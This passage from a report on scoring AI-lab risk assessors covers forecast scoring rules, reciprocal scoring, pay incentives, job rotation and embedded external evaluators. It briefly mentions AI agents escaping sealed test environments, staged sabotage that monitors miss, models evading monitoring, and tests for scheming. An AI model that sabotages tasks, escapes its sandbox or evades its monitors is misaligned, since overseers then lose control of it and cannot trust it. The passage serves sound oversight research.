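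Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, add that engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, whereas general-purpose AI can fail in ways that nobody has listed. They consider it an open question how to validate such risk models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a careful way to obtain the separate probabilities. Experts practise on simple calibration exercises, make their own estimates, discuss them while experienced forecasters question their reasoning, and then revise them. This should produce better estimates, but someone still has to check them against events.

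#### Near misses

Near misses can provide extra data for scoring forecasts because they are more common than disasters, but they are easy to misread. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, define them as events in which chance helped to avert a failure, and argue that managers tend to count them as successes and feel safer afterwards. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people can also become more careful after a near miss if they see it as a disaster that almost happened.

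Anthropic discovered that its biological-weapons filters had been off for contractors. Its staff found no clear misuse in the conversations they read, so an assessor could count the episode either as proof that contractors are trustworthy or as a safeguard failure that happened to do no harm. A lab can prevent this argument by deciding in advance which events will count. If the question is "Will any filter be off for more than a day?", the answer in this case is yes, whether or not anyone misused the model.

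Counting near misses doesn't show how often one turns into a disaster. Suppose a lab has four serious incidents a year. If one in 100 ends in catastrophe, the yearly risk is about 4%, but if one in 10,000 does, the risk is about 0.04%. An assessor could forecast the number of incidents perfectly and still be wrong about the risk of catastrophe by a factor of 100.

The biggest weakness of scoring assessors on small events is that skill at forecasting these may not carry over to large ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that forecasters may be well calibrated on short, precise questions, such as whether a model will pass a certain test score by a given date, but poorly calibrated on long, vague ones. A good record on small events is therefore only mildly reassuring about an assessor's view of catastrophe, though a bad record is a good reason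 to doubt it.

### Forecasts that depend on a decision

Managers usually want to know how their own choices would change the risk. An assessor might forecast a 5% chance of a serious leak within six months if the lab releases a model with an extra filter, and a 30% chance without the filter. After the lab chooses, somebody scores the forecast for that option and cancels the other.

Assessors face no penalty for a cancelled forecast, which invites exaggeration. An assessor who badly wants the filter could put the risk without it at 90% instead of 30%, knowing that if the lab adopts the filter, nobody will score the forecast. A lab could discourage this by occasionally choosing between options at random, but this would be sensible only when little is at stake, such as when deciding which of two monitoring tools to try first.

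Readers can also mistake the gap between the two forecasts for the effect of the decision. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of face masks in the Covid-19 pandemic. Governments were more likely to require masks when many people were dying, so a forecaster could honestly predict more deaths with a mask rule than without one, while believing that masks save lives. Labs likewise tend to add safeguards to the models that worry them most.

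Karger and colleagues avoid the confusion by asking what would happen if the government introduced the rule immediately, with everything else unchanged. Decision-makers need that answer, but nobody can ever fully check it, because we can't observe what happens both with and without the rule.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Forecasts that can't be compared with the outcome can still be compared with other forecasts. In what Karger and colleagues call reciprocal scoring, the organisers recruit people with good forecasting records and divide them into two teams that don't communicate. Each person earns a reward for predicting the other team's median forecast. Anyone who expects the other team to work hard and get close to the truth should do the same.

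The method could also reward people who make no effort. Suppose three people must estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all write zero and win. Karger and colleagues argue that one person known to take the task seriously is enough to prevent this, because the others can then win only by working out what a serious answer would be.

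In a test of the idea, 1,284 people forecast ten things a few weeks ahead, including Covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They were randomly split into three groups. The Brier group competed for prizes based on Brier scores. The reciprocal group competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The unscored group knew that a lottery would decide the prizes. On the main measure, the two scored groups were equally accurate, and both beat the unscored group by about 0.2 standard deviations. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of each forecast, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group but still beat the unscored group.

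The experiment is also rare randomised evidence that people forecast better when they expect to be scored, although the participants were survey-takers with $100 at stake, not professionals with careers to protect. It is weaker evidence for reciprocal scoring itself. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that participants predicted an expert panel's answers, not each other's, so the experiment was closer to scoring people against an expert's answer.

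A second study used the full method. In the summer of 2020, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted how 13 policies or bundles of policies would affect American deaths from Covid-19. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83, but this agreement did not guarantee accuracy. Both teams underestimated how many people would die without any change in policy. Their combined middle forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but almost 379,000 people died. For 2021 it was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

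Reciprocal scoring also discourages assessors from using information that only they have. An assessor who has seen alarming test results that the other team hasn't will score best by ignoring them. Karger and colleagues reply that in large teams somebody else will probably find the same information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding it, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. That argument may hold for a newspaper article in an obscure language, but not for a confidential test result that three people at a lab have read. A lab that tried reciprocal scoring would need to give both teams the same access to its confidential information.

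*Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes reciprocal scoring for forecasts of human extinction and similar disasters, because feedback on the accuracy of such forecasts comes so slowly. The reciprocal scores would supplement ordinary accuracy scores.

#### Why rewarding agreement is not enough

Peer prediction, the method that Miller and colleagues propose, addresses a different temptation, which is to hide a result that other testers probably won't share. Suppose two testers each examine a safeguard that is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong safeguard holds in 85% of tests and a weak one in 45%. If one tester finds that the safeguard breaks, there is still a 54% chance that the other will find that it holds. If the lab pays testers for agreeing, the first tester therefore has an incentive to hide the failure.

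Peer prediction removes this incentive by treating each tester's report as a forecast of the other's. If the first tester says "broke", the system calculates a 54% chance that the second will say "held", and scores that forecast against the second tester's actual report. If the first tester says "held", the system uses 71% instead. Since 54% is the correct figure for someone who saw the safeguard break, that tester can expect a lower penalty for telling the truth. Under the logarithmic score, the expected penalty is 0.69 for telling the truth and 0.75 for lying.

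Miller and colleagues proved that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. They didn't test the method on real reviewers, and they acknowledge that reviewers could collude or might not trust a formula they can't check. The method also requires figures such as the 85% and 45%. A lab could estimate these from hundreds of past safeguard tests, but not from past AI catastrophes, so the method is better suited to routine reviews than to the final risk rating.

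It also fails when reviewers are the yes-men Prendergast describes, as Miller and colleagues point out. If reviewers know what the boss thinks, and the boss's opinion also influences the next reviewer, no scoring formula can separate what the reviewers found from what they think the boss wants to hear.

Both methods fail when forecasters share a bias. If everyone at a lab is too optimistic, an optimistic assessor will predict colleagues' answers very well. The German banks that underestimated their lending risks might have scored very well if they had graded each other's estimates. Comparing forecasters can reveal carelessness or eccentricity, but only events, or people who don't share the bias, can reveal an error that everyone makes.

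### Grading the reasoning

An assessor can reach a sensible estimate through bad reasoning, or be unlucky after reasoning well, so a lab could also ask reviewers to grade the written reasoning behind each forecast. The reviewers should not know the outcome, because someone who knows that a filter failed will find the warning signs obvious.

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) shows how an AI model can grade the reasoning behind a forecast. The model receives a question, the rules for settling it, a forecast and the forecaster's reasons, then gives the reasoning 0, 1 or 2 points on each of 60 patterns. One is "grit", which includes perseverance despite extreme uncertainty.

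The model may know the outcome even though its instructions don't state it. One of the questions asks whether talks with North Korea would resume before 2014, and a model trained on later news might well remember whether they did. People have the same problem, because a lab's staff will usually have heard about a serious incident. Reviewers could avoid this by grading the reasoning before the deadline passes, when nobody knows the answer.

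People who grade an assessor's reasoning may reward good writing, giving high marks to a poor estimate because the assessor lists every consideration in elegant prose. The lab can check this by grading the reasoning on questions that events will settle and seeing whether the forecasts with high marks also get good Brier scores. If they don't, the lab has no reason to trust the marks on questions about catastrophe.

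### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A good warning can worsen an assessor's score if the lab acts on it. Suppose an assessor says there is a 60% chance that outside testers will break a filter within three months. The lab repairs the filter in response, and the testers fail. The assessor gets a Brier score of 0.36, worse than the 0.25 they would have got for saying 50%, although the warning may have been right.

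An excellent assessor can look like an alarmist if the lab fixes the flaws it is warned about before testers can find them. Suppose an assessor gives ten warnings, each with a 60% chance that testers will find a flaw. The lab acts on the five most convincing, all of which concern real flaws that testers would have found. It ignores the other five, and testers find a flaw in one. Six of the ten warnings were correct, which matches the 60% forecast, but the test results confirm only one.

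| How the lab scores the ten warnings | Share that came true | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| It counts them all, including those it acted on | 1 in 10 | 0.34 |
| It cancels those it acted on | 1 in 5 | 0.32 |
| It tests the old, unrepaired versions | 6 in 10 | 0.24 |

Only the last method shows that the assessor was perfectly calibrated. Cancelling the forecasts that the lab acted on removes the most persuasive warnings from the score. It also lets managers erase an embarrassing forecast by making a trivial change in response to it.

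When a warning has led to a repair, the best way to check it is to test the unrepaired version, where that is possible. A lab can keep a copy of an unrepaired filter and let testers attack it in isolation. It can't release a dangerous model to find out whether a warning about it was correct, but it could ask independent engineers whether the flaw existed and whether the repair was necessary. The lab should record their opinion separately from observed outcomes.

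### Forecasters who can influence the result

Some assessors can make their own forecasts come true. Miller and colleagues mention a member of an admissions committee who can veto any applicant. If the member gives an applicant a bad rating and then vetoes them, the rating will match the committee's decision.

The head of a lab's internal testing team has similar power. If that person forecasts only a 10% chance that the team will break a safeguard, they can protect their score by not trying very hard. Someone who decides which incidents count as "serious" can keep the count close to their forecast. An assessor who has forecast a 90% chance of a break-in gains a little by leaving a known flaw unfixed.

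Forecasters sometimes influence outcomes for the better. If an engineer forecasts a 2% chance that a filter will fail and then checks it every day, the lab is safer. But the score then measures diligence as well as foresight, so it is weaker evidence that the engineer can judge risks that nobody controls.

The simplest protection is for assessors to forecast what outside testers will find, and for someone who made no forecast to decide what happened. Where one person must both forecast and decide what happened, the lab can still ask for the forecast but leave it out when comparing assessors.

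### How to make "very low" checkable

A verbal rating becomes checkable only when everyone knows what event it describes, over what period, and what range of probabilities it covers. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that the EU's Code of Practice accepts words such as "moderate" as well as numerical estimates, so a lab can comply without attaching numbers. It would not be difficult to add them. The ranges below are invented:

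| Rating | Chance of a catastrophe within 12 months |
|---|---|
| Very low | Below 0.1% |
| Low | 0.1% to 1% |
| Medium | 1% to 10% |
| High | Above 10% |

The lab would then define the event. It could set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, and say how much an AI model must have contributed. It would name the people who will decide whether the event happened, the evidence they may use, and their deadline. It would also say whether the forecast still counts if the company withdraws the model halfway through the year.

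These ranges would expose contradictions, although the rating still couldn't be scored within anyone's lifetime. If an assessor's own probabilities for the steps towards sabotage multiply to 1%, the overall rating can't be "very low". The ranges would also prevent two colleagues from using "low" for risks that differ by a factor of 50.

Assessors should also give their best estimate rather than a deliberately cautious one. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn girl who was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 negative results. A cautiously high estimate of the test's false-alarm rate implied that she had about a 2% chance of having the disorder, while the best estimate implied about 5%. The cautious estimate was therefore falsely reassuring. A lab that wants a safety margin can add one openly afterwards.

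### A score sheet for one quarter

The sheet below shows how a lab might score two assessors. The questions, forecasts and results are invented. Each question is worded so that "yes" is the worrying answer.

| Will this happen by the end of the quarter? | Who settles it | A's forecast | B's forecast | Result | A's Brier score | B's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers get past the biology filter on at least five of ten set tasks | Testing company | 40% | 50% | Yes | 0.36 | 0.25 |
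| An agent reaches the internet from a sealed test environment | Security staff, from network logs | 10% | 20% | No | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| A filter is off for over 24 hours on a platform that should have it | Automatic daily check | 5% | 20% | Yes | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| A model scores 85% or more on a named test of research skill | Evaluation team | 20% | 10% | No | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Monitoring misses more than 10 of 100 staged acts of sabotage | Internal auditors | 20% | 40% | No | 0.04 | 0.16 |
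| **Average** | | | | | **0.27** | **0.22** |

B did better, including on the logarithmic score, where the average penalty was 0.63 for B and 0.89 for A. But most of the difference comes from the filter that was off. If it had stayed on, A would have done better, 0.09 to 0.10. One quarter is far too short to tell which is the better forecaster.

The sheet can show signs of bias earlier. A's probabilities add up to 0.95, so A expected about one worrying event, and two happened. That difference means little in one quarter. But if A gave the same forecasts for two years, they would add up to 7.6 events. If the outcomes were independent and A's probabilities were right, there would be only about a 1% chance of seeing 14 or more. The lab could do the same sum for its whole team and find out whether its assessors were generally too optimistic long before it could rank them.

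Both assessors must answer every question, and somebody else should choose the questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) shows that average Brier scores reward people for skipping hard questions. Someone with an average of 0.09 can expect to worsen it by answering any question where the true probability lies between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly. An assessor free to choose would therefore skip the question about the biology filter, the sort of uncertain question on which the lab most needs advice.

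The lab should also score each assessor against actual events before comparing the assessors with each other. Serafini and colleagues criticise a scheme in which earthquake forecasters in effect bet against each other and share the winnings. If the true chance of an earthquake is 0.1% and the only rival forecasts 0.4%, a forecaster maximises their expected winnings by forecasting 0%. In a lab where one assessor overestimates risks, such a scheme would reward the others for calling every disaster impossible.

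## How should scores affect pay, promotion and dismissal?

If a lab ranked its risk assessors after scoring them for a quarter, the ranking would mostly reflect luck, because they would have answered so few questions. Managers would still be tempted to use it to set bonuses.

### How long does skill take to show?

Suppose two assessors have long-run average Brier scores of 0.18 and 0.20, and their scores on single questions have a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 0.25. If each answers 20 questions, with none in common, the gap between their averages has a standard deviation of 0.25 × √(2/20), or about 0.08, which is four times the real difference between them. The worse assessor will have the better average about 40% of the time.

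Giving both assessors the same questions helps, because a surprising outcome then worsens both scores. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) shows that the standard deviation of the gap between their scores is then at most the typical difference between their forecasts, divided by the square root of the number of questions. The last column below assumes that their forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points.

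| Questions each | Worse assessor looks better, separate questions | Worse assessor looks better, shared questions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40% | At most 33% |
| 200 | 21% | At most 8% |
| 1,000 | 4% | Below 0.1% |

A lab could perhaps write and settle 200 questions a year, or about four a week. Few labs could manage 1,000.

Luck matters even more when a manager singles out one person from a whole team. If 19 assessors have a true score of 0.18 and a weaker one has 0.20, and each answers 20 separate questions, the weaker assessor comes last about 9% of the time. A lab that dismissed whoever came last would therefore lose a good assessor about 91% of the time. Even after 200 questions each, the weaker assessor comes last only about 27% of the time.

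In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated contests in which 300 people each answered 100 questions. When the best contestants were almost perfect, the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the very best never won. The best contestants gave nearly identical answers and so got nearly identical scores, while in each contest a few of the many slightly worse forecasters happened to err in the right direction. The effect was weaker when even the best contestants made sizeable errors. Aldous also assumed that people's errors were unrelated, which is unlikely among colleagues who read the same test results.

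A team's average is less noisy than an individual's. If 20 assessors answer 20 different questions each, the lab has 400 results. A team with a true score of 0.20 would then look better than one with 0.18 only about 13% of the time. The lab could use such averages to compare this year's team with last year's, provided the questions were about equally hard. The comparison works only if the assessors answer different questions, since one surprising outcome on a shared question can worsen everyone's score at once. Shared questions are better for comparing individual assessors.

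### Prizes reward exaggeration

The Brier score rewards honesty only if forecasters care about the score itself. If the lab gives a prize to whoever scores best, forecasters care about beating each other instead.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how exaggerating can help a forecaster beat a rival. One forecaster thinks an event is 80% likely, and the rival thinks it is 90% likely. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster considers 20% likely. If the first forecaster says 95% instead, they win if the event happens, which they consider 80% likely. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) found that forecasters who want to beat a rival should typically exaggerate in this way, towards 0% or 100%.

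People do play such games. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results said that he had modelled what his rivals would probably submit, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize. MacKay admits to doing the opposite in his mathematics department's World Cup contest. When he was leading with a few matches to go, he switched to more cautious forecasts to make sure he didn't lose. These were almost the same as the bookmakers' odds, which the colleague in second place had been submitting throughout the contest. MacKay won by 0.002, and thinks he was probably lucky.

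A bonus for reaching a target has the same fault. Suppose an assessor earns £5,000 for an average Brier score below 0.15 over ten questions, and the first nine scores total 1.45. The assessor believes the last risk is 30%, but forecasting 30% would add at least 0.09 and lose the bonus. Forecasting 20% would add only 0.04 if the event didn't happen, so the assessor would expect a 70% chance of the bonus from understating the risk. A rule that dismisses anyone who falls below a set standard creates a similar temptation, because someone about to be dismissed has little to lose by gambling.

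Witkowski and colleagues proved that a contest can always make honesty the best strategy only if it picks the winner partly at random. In their lottery, everyone starts with an equal chance of the prize, and a person's chance rises or falls depending on how much better or worse they score than their colleagues' average. This makes honesty the best strategy, but skill barely improves the chance of winning. In a team of 20, an assessor who scores 0.02 better than their colleagues' average has a 5.1% chance instead of 5%.

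They also propose holding one lottery per question and giving the prize to whoever wins most often. With enough questions the best forecaster almost always wins, but a team of 20 would need hundreds of thousands of questions for a lead of 0.02 to reliably decide the prize. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) describes a contest that needs far fewer questions, but it lets people shade their forecasts slightly. Even that contest needs roughly as many questions as it would take to find a good forecaster if everyone were honest, so contest design can't remove the problem of luck.

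MacKay's simpler advice is that any bonus based on the Brier score should be proportional to it, with no targets and no prizes for coming first.

### Crying wolf and choosing easy questions

Assessors can also protect themselves by warning about everything. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, use the term "accountability ping-pong" to describe how critics blame intelligence agencies for both false alarms and missed threats. If a lab mainly punishes missed threats, its assessors will learn to call every risk serious.

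The Brier score does little to discourage people from overstating the risk of rare events. Someone who believes a risk is 1% but says 10% worsens their expected score by only 0.008. MacKay describes a proper score for rare disasters that penalises false alarms more heavily. A forecaster who states a probability *q* scores 1 − *q* if the disaster doesn't happen, and 1 − *q* plus the natural logarithm of *q*, which is negative, if it does.

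With a payment of £1,000 a quarter, this rule would leave an assessor who says 1% with £990 and one who says 10% with £900. If the disaster happened, the first would lose a further £4,605 and the second £2,303. An assessor who believes the risk is 1% can expect £944 for saying so and £877 for saying 10%. The penalties are larger than the payment, so the lab would have to hold back more than a year's payments to collect them, or keep score in points instead of money.

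An average Brier score can also reward the wrong skill. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a test with 50 questions about events that are 50% likely and 50 about events that are 5% likely. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly, but says 50% on all the others, scores 0.125. One with no special knowledge of the rare events who is moderately good at the others scores about 0.10, which is a better score. A lab worried about disasters may well prefer the first forecaster. It should therefore score rare and common events separately, as well as choosing the questions itself so that forecasters can't pick the easy ones.

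### Should managers judge the forecast or the reasoning?

Because luck matters so much, judging assessors on their reasoning might seem fairer than judging them on their accuracy. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared these approaches over ten months with 1,850 people in a forecasting tournament on world politics. The researchers gave everyone the same 90 minutes of training, then told a randomly chosen third that they would be judged on accuracy, another third on reasoning, and the rest on both equally.

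Half of each forecaster's reasoning score came from habits that had predicted accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The rest came from other forecasters' ratings of that person's written explanations.

| Judged on | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Explanations that led a reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.139 | 8.2% |
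| Both | 0.149 | 9.9% |
| Reasoning | 0.165 | 10.6% |

(The Brier scores are converted to the modern scale.)

The people judged on accuracy forecast best, and their lead over those judged on reasoning grew during the season. The difference between individuals was about 0.009, smaller than the difference between group averages. Those judged on reasoning wrote more persuasive explanations, but when readers changed their minds, their accuracy improved by about the same amount whichever group had written the explanation. A lab needs accurate forecasts and executives who understand them, so judging people on both accuracy and reasoning looks like a sensible compromise.

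The experiment doesn't settle whether being judged made the difference. People judged on accuracy received their scores each time a question closed, about three times a month. Those judged on reasoning learned the outcomes but didn't see their accuracy scores until the season ended. Frequent feedback may explain much of the difference, and a lab can provide it without changing anyone's pay. A separate group that wasn't accountable to anyone did much worse than a group judged on accuracy (0.206 against 0.141), but Chang and colleagues warn that the two groups were not well matched.

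No one's career depended on the result either. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a University of Pennsylvania dissertation, found that holding people accountable generally didn't help with highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made them perform worse. Forecasting AI disasters may well be both highly random and politically charged.

#### Who marks the reasoning?

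Human readers are not very good judges of reasoning. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* found that their ratings correlated strongly with length (0.62), although longer explanations did not come with more accurate forecasts. Marks from an AI model tracked accuracy better, and were more useful for spotting weak forecasters than for picking out the best. A forecaster's past accuracy was a better guide than either the human ratings or the AI marks. Until new recruits have a track record, a lab might therefore use AI marks to decide which of them need help. If it tied pay to the marks, staff would soon learn to write whatever earned high ones.

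It also matters whom assessors answer to. Beck (2017), introducing an interview with Tetlock, notes that accountability sometimes leads people to conform to their audience's views, much like Prendergast's yes-men.

#### Sharing what you know

A contest also gives assessors a reason to withhold information from each other. An assessor who finds a gap in the monitoring could improve every colleague's forecast by mentioning it, but might then lose to them. Paying assessors in proportion to their own scores removes that risk, but still doesn't reward them for sharing what they find.

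When an explanation led a reader to change a forecast, Chang and colleagues credited the explanation with any gain in accuracy, and a lab could reward writers for that gain. If a reader moves from 30% to 20% on an event that doesn't happen, the reader's Brier score improves from 0.09 to 0.04, and the lab could reward the writer for the 0.05 improvement. Two friends could abuse this by deliberately starting with bad forecasts and then pretending to persuade each other, so the lab would have to score the first forecasts as well.

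### Handing the work to a successor

At a multinational bank in Argentina, loan officers managed the bank's dealings with companies and also rated how risky those companies were, so a bad rating reflected on the officer's own work. The bank's policy was to move each company to a new officer after about three years. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) compared the officers' ratings with those that other banks gave the same companies.

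During the first two years, the ratings became more optimistic and less informative. By the end of the second year, after allowing for other banks' ratings, companies rated 2 (on a scale from 1, the safest, to 5) were no more likely to default than companies rated 1. By the end of the third year, when a handover was likely, companies rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default than those rated 1. The ratings improved even where the bank later kept the same officer, so the prospect of a successor seems to have been enough to improve them. Computer-generated ratings based on the companies' accounts and payment history showed no such pattern.

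The officers had good reason to hide bad news, but a stronger reason to reveal it before a successor did. Officers who downgraded a company in the third year went on to manage 15% fewer companies. If a successor exposed the problem instead, the damage to the first officer's career was two to four times as great. New officers' careers did not suffer if they downgraded a company in their first six months. The bank did not need mass dismissals to achieve this, and all but one of the officers still worked there at the end of the seven years studied. But the prospect of a handover had no effect on the oldest quarter of officers, presumably because their reputations were secure, and it might not affect senior staff at a lab either.

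Rotation can backfire when the successor can't check the predecessor's work. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, studied one-year loans to Indian farmers who kept no financial records. Loans that officers made in the last six months of their expected three-year posting were 10% more likely to default than earlier ones, and those from the last month were 22% more likely. Bhowal and colleagues conclude that both the outgoing officer and the successor made less effort because the bank couldn't tell which of them to blame.

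An AI lab could avoid this problem by making assessors hand over their test results, probabilities and reasons to their successors. A successor who received only a "very low" risk rating would be in much the same position as the bank's new officers in India.

### What would dismissing people achieve?

Brokers seem to gain a little accuracy because weak analysts leave sooner. A lab with 20 assessors would gain even less. Suppose half have a true score of 0.18 and half 0.20, and each year the lab replaces the two with the worst scores after everyone has answered 20 separate questions. On average, about 1.3 of the two will be weak. If half of all recruits are also weak, the number of weak assessors falls by only 0.3 in the first year, which improves the team's average score by 0.0003. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, judging individuals on accuracy instead of reasoning improved scores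 by about 30 times as much.

The lab would also lose two people who know its systems. If their replacements score just 0.01 worse while learning the job than they eventually will, the team's average worsens by 0.001, more than three times what the lab gained.

Dismissal makes more sense when an assessor is very bad at the job. An assessor with a true score of 0.30 would do better by answering 50% to every question. After 50 separate questions, that assessor has less than a 1% chance of scoring better than a colleague with a true score of 0.18.

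#### Dismissing the person who warned you

Managers could use a poor score as an excuse to dismiss someone whose warnings they dislike. If the two assessors in the first example each answer 20 separate questions a quarter, the better one scores worse than the other in about 40% of quarters. A manager who can choose which quarter to cite therefore has about an 87% chance of finding such a quarter within a year. The manager could also count good warnings as mistakes if the lab acted on them and prevented the predicted events.

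Employers may punish bad news without meaning to silence anyone. The Argentine bank gave less work to officers who downgraded companies late in their posting. This may have been reasonable, because those officers had helped to manage the loans. If a lab doesn't ask people to assess safeguards they built themselves, it can hold the builders responsible for a weak safeguard without punishing the person who reported it.

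Some simple rules would make it harder to use inaccuracy as a pretext for dismissing an assessor. The lab should decide in advance how many questions and how long a period will count. It should then score every question from that period, except warnings it acted on without also testing the unrepaired version. A board committee should approve any dismissal for inaccuracy, after comparing the assessor with colleagues who were equally inaccurate but understated the risks. If the lab kept those colleagues, inaccuracy is probably not the real reason for the dismissal.

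The committee should also allow for the size of the team. Among 20 equally good assessors, there is about a 37% chance that at least one will score two or more standard deviations below the expected score by luck alone. A low score is a good reason to investigate, but it is rarely enough to justify dismissal.

These rules would also protect an assessor who really does raise baseless alarms, possibly for a year or two. Whistleblower laws such as California's may help someone who warns the authorities, but if the employer gives a poor Brier score as the reason for dismissal, the assessor could still struggle to show that the warning was the real reason.

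### Three schemes for a team of 20

The schemes below are based on this evidence and do not describe what any lab does. In each, assessors submit their forecasts before discussing them, and nobody judges the outcome of a question they forecast.

| | Weighted advice | Team bonus | Rotating files |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the questions?** | An internal auditor, who sets 200 a year for everyone | An internal auditor, who sets 20 different questions a year for each assessor | An internal auditor, who sets a standard list for each type of risk |
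| **Who settles them?** | Other auditors, from logs and test results | Other auditors, from logs and test results | Security and testing staff who report to neither assessor |
| **Who sees the scores?** | Each assessor sees their own; the head of risk sees them all once a year | Everyone sees the team's score; assessors also see their own | Both assessors, the head of risk and a board committee |
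| **What follows?** | More accurate assessors count for more in the team's estimate | Everyone's bonus rises in proportion to the team's accuracy | Promotion panels credit problems reported before a handover and penalise hidden ones |
| **What remains unsolved?** | Executives can ignore the estimate | Individuals gain little from extra effort | Successors may share the same blind spots |

The questions would take a manageable amount of staff time. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to draft 14,073 questions, mostly about public affairs, and kept the best 1,499. They estimate that about 4% of those were too flawed to settle, and that their AI system settled about 95% correctly. A person took 13 minutes to check each question carefully, so the 200 questions in the first scheme would take about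 43 hours a year. A lab's questions would often depend on confidential logs, which could take longer to check. It would also be unwise to let a model settle questions about its own misbehaviour.

**Weighted advice**, which gives more weight to the estimates of people with better scores, does the least harm if the lab mistakes luck for skill. Suppose the more accurate half of the team puts a risk at 10% and the other half puts it at 4%. Counting the first half twice raises the team's estimate from 7% to 8%. If the lab has misjudged which half is better, the estimate is slightly off, but nobody has lost a job. Weighting would also provide the regular feedback that may have helped the forecasters Chang and colleagues studied. But it gives executives no reason to listen, and US officials mostly ignored an intelligence-community prediction market whose forecasts were fairly accurate.

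**The team bonus** removes the reason to hide information from colleagues. The lab could offer each person £10,000 and deduct £10,000 multiplied by the team's average Brier score. The payment can never be negative, so the lab doesn't need a cut-off, which would encourage gambling. A team that scored 0.20 would get £8,000 each, and one that scored 0.18 would get £8,200. But a team that answered 50% to everything would score 0.25 and still get £7,500 each, so most of the money would not reward accuracy. If one assessor in a team of 20 improved by 0.02 and the others stayed the same, that assessor would earn an extra £10. The lab could offer a larger bonus, but the assessor would still receive only a twentieth of what their improvement added to the team's total bonus.

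**Rotating files** between assessors would follow the Argentine bank's practice. Each assessor would cover one type of risk, such as models evading their monitoring, for perhaps 18 months. The successor would make new forecasts from the raw evidence before reading the old ones, and the board committee would see both sets. An assessor who had been too reassuring would therefore have a reason to admit it before the handover. The lab would lose some expertise with each move, though less than if people left the company. The scheme would fail if both assessors underestimated the same risk, or if they quietly agreed not to embarrass each other.

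None of the schemes would score a lab's estimate of the yearly risk of catastrophe. A lab could still start with weighted advice, which requires no contract changes, and add rotation once its assessors keep records that a successor could check. It should add the bonus last, when it has a few years of scores and knows how much they vary by chance.

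## Would outside assessors be more accurate?

A lab that scored its risk assessors carefully would still rely on people whose employer profits from releasing its models. Outside assessors gain nothing directly from a release, but they usually know much less about the model. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outsiders work inside their companies, which could make assessors both independent and well informed.

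### Less bias or better information?

The main argument for outside assessors is that they would be less biased. Finance ministries and banks made larger errors in the direction that suited them when they had more to gain, and a lab has much to gain from a reassuring answer. Outsiders can also publish their work, so other researchers can check it for mistakes. If several outsiders assess the same model, readers can compare their answers, as investors compare stockbrokers' forecasts.

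Insiders have better information and get it earlier. They can examine a model during training, read the records of its everyday work and question the engineer who built the monitoring. Outsiders have often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the problem that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Insiders can also act on what they find. A risk team can ask to halt a training run on the day it sees something alarming, while an outsider may not know the run exists.

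An invented example shows how these advantages trade off. Suppose a safeguard has a 20% chance of failing. Insiders' estimates are 6 percentage points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Outsiders' estimates are right on average, but with a standard deviation of 8 points. The average squared error is the bias squared plus the standard deviation squared, which is 36 + 9 = 45 for the insiders and 64 for the outsiders. The insiders are more accurate despite their bias. But if working inside the lab reduced the outsiders' standard deviation to 5 points without biasing them, their average squared error would fall to 25, making them more accurate than the insiders.

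### Evaluators inside the labs

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with nearly the same access to a lab's systems, staff and documents as an employee. Inspectors already work on site in banking, nuclear power and meat production, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a GovAI paper by Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026).

METR tried the idea first, at Anthropic in March 2026, and found several previously unknown weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its AI agents. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to an ongoing arrangement. OpenAI's Sam Altman then also promised outside evaluators employee-like access, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft voiced general support.

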